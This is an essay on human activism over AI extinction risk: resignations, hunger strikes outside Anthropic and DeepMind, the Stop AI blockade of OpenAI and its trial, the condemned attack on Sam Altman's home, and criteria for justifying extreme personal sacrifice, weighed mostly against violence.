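Moral limits on harming others still allow people to make large sacrifices themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that he estimated were about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released most of them from the promise. His refusal was more likely to succeed because he objected to something specific that the company could change.

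The effect of a resignation is usually harder to trace. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, rose from about 100 after the Hugging Face attack to 681 in the week of his warning. Other alarming news about AI may have contributed to the rise, and new volunteers do not necessarily make anyone safer.

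Mediafax's *Extincția este pe masă* reports that marchers in San Francisco that month asked OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs. An employee who leaves can deprive the company of scarce skills and make her warning more credible. But if the most cautious employees leave, their replacements may be less likely to object to a dangerous decision. An employee should therefore consider what she could change by staying and whether she knows something that outsiders need to hear.

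Hunger strikers risk their own health. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he wanted the company to stop endangering lives, to work for an international halt to the AI race, and to have Dario Amodei explain his right to take such risks. In London, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi stopped eating outside Google DeepMind, with a smaller demand. Thubron's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (2025) reports that he wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if other leading companies also stopped.

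Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, when his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The strikes received wide press coverage, but Morgan reports in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that neither company responded.

Trazzi later organised marches, which drew nearly 200 people in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, and about 400 in July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The marchers asked every major company to promise to pause if all the others did. Their website cites a January interview in which Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. His answer is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that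 the strike led to it, and DeepMind made no formal commitment.

In late November 2026, Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to continue for more than 40 days. Reichstadter's month of bad press did not change Anthropic's plans, so the prospect of more is weak grounds for risking permanent injury. Someone who ruins her health, like someone who burns out, can also contribute less later. The harm is rarely limited to the striker, and Reichstadter, for example, has two children.

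### What did peaceful lawbreaking achieve?

Civil disobedience can be a reasonable way to draw attention to an injustice when protesters act openly, avoid violence and accept the legal consequences. It still burdens other people, even if only employees who can't get into their office.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. They refused to move when the police told them they could continue protesting on a public pavement a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). A jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of four minor offences. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of the charges on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to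 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven.

Kaufmyn's lawyer used the necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. Courts generally ask whether the danger was immediate, whether the defendant had a lawful alternative, and whether she could reasonably expect her act to prevent the harm. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified on her behalf, but the jury rejected the defence. A jury could believe that AI might cause extinction and still doubt that chaining a door would do much to prevent it.

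The jail sentence brought publicity. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger's suggestion that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks, however, disobeyed the segregation rules she wanted to end, whereas Kaufmyn broke a trespass law to protest about something else. Tens of thousands of people boycotted Montgomery's buses for more than a year after Parks's protest, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to answer an emailed invitation to Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Kaufmyn has since said the group is turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators have the power to stop the companies. Members could have lobbied legislators without blocking a door first, although people may listen more closely to someone who has been to jail for her beliefs.

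Other groups disagree about such tactics. Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, interrupts industry events, while PauseAI forbids its members from taking direct action. A speech by one Pull The Plug member at a London conference drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, but nobody has measured which approach does more to change AI policy.

### Why do AI's critics reject violence?

In April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that his lawyer and parents say he was having a severe mental health crisis. The criminal case was still at an early stage in July, when a judge set the date of his preliminary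 hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Groups that oppose AI development condemned the attack at once. PauseAI, whose public chat server the man had used, said that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) adds that the group sees peaceful campaigning partly as a way to keep frightened people from acting alone. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN that the attack was the opposite of everything PauseAI stands for (Duffy 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). Stop AI, which does break the law, said that it exists to protect human life and condones no violence, according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Krueger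 has said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", but he calls only for non-violent action.

Violence would also probably fail. If one executive could no longer work, another would take over, and rival companies would carry on. Companies would have reason to become more secretive, and frightened employees would be less willing to talk to critics. Slowing AI down requires help from voters, governments and people inside the companies, and attacks would alienate them.

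Signs of such a backlash appeared after the attack on Altman's home. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. Some of the company's technical staff publicly disagreed, and one said it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers". Critics who had nothing to do with the attack had to spend time distancing themselves from it.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow governments or end occupations, and movements with better prospects may have found it easier to stay peaceful. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that violence works where persuasion is slow.

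### Do people who live normally really believe the danger?

Critics sometimes say that people who warn that AI will kill everyone can't really believe it, because believers would do something more drastic than write essays. This inference works only if believers would usually act drastically. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a friend sincerely believes the warning, and that 2% of believers would take extreme action while nobody else would. Seeing the friend go to work as usual should lower that person's confidence only from 80% to 79.7%.

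Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to check whether people who say the world will *definitely* end soon are acting accordingly. But many people say only that it might end and that nobody knows when, in which case much of normal life still makes sense. He also warns against ignoring a risk just because nobody will stake their life on it.

Even near-certainty that the world will change radically would not justify an extreme act that wouldn't work. A patient with an untreatable illness doesn't need to have a random operation to show that she believes her diagnosis. Many Americans feared a world war in the 1980s, but they had no obvious way to prevent one by doing something desperate.

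Camping's followers showed that extreme behaviour, though good evidence of a person's confidence, is poor evidence that she is right. Mowshowitz says that wanting to satisfy people who ask why you haven't burned your bridges is a "really bad reason" to burn them. A fairer test of sincerity is whether someone takes easy steps that follow from what she says. It would be reasonable to doubt the sincerity of a man who says AI will probably kill his children but won't spend ten minutes writing to his representative about it.

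### What would an extreme act have to achieve?

Before taking an extreme step for the common good, a person should have good reason to believe all of the following:

1. There is a clear way for the act to reduce the danger.
2. It would still do more good than harm after others had reacted to it.
3. No cheaper or lawful step would do as well.
4. Well-informed people outside her own circle agree, after hearing the case against it.
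5. The serious costs fall on people who have accepted them.

The table applies these conditions to the cases above. It leaves out the fourth because there is little record of whom the people involved consulted.

| | Clear way to work | More good than harm | No cheaper step | Costs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | Yes | Probably | Probably | Mostly |
| Hunger strikes in 2025 | Weak | Unknown | No | Mostly |
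| OpenAI blockade | Weak | Unknown | No | Partly |
| Violence | No | No | No | No |

These ratings are judgements, and people who know more about a case could reasonably change some of them. But all five conditions have to hold, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If the conditions were independent, someone who was 80% sure of each should be only 33% sure that all five held. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the conditions are correlated. For example, an act that clearly works is also more likely to win agreement.

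An employee might meet all five if she had documents showing that her company was hiding a specific danger, had already raised it with managers and regulators, and had taken advice from a lawyer and an independent expert. Very few people will ever be in that position. She could lose her career and perhaps her freedom by publishing the documents, but doing so would give others the information they needed to act.
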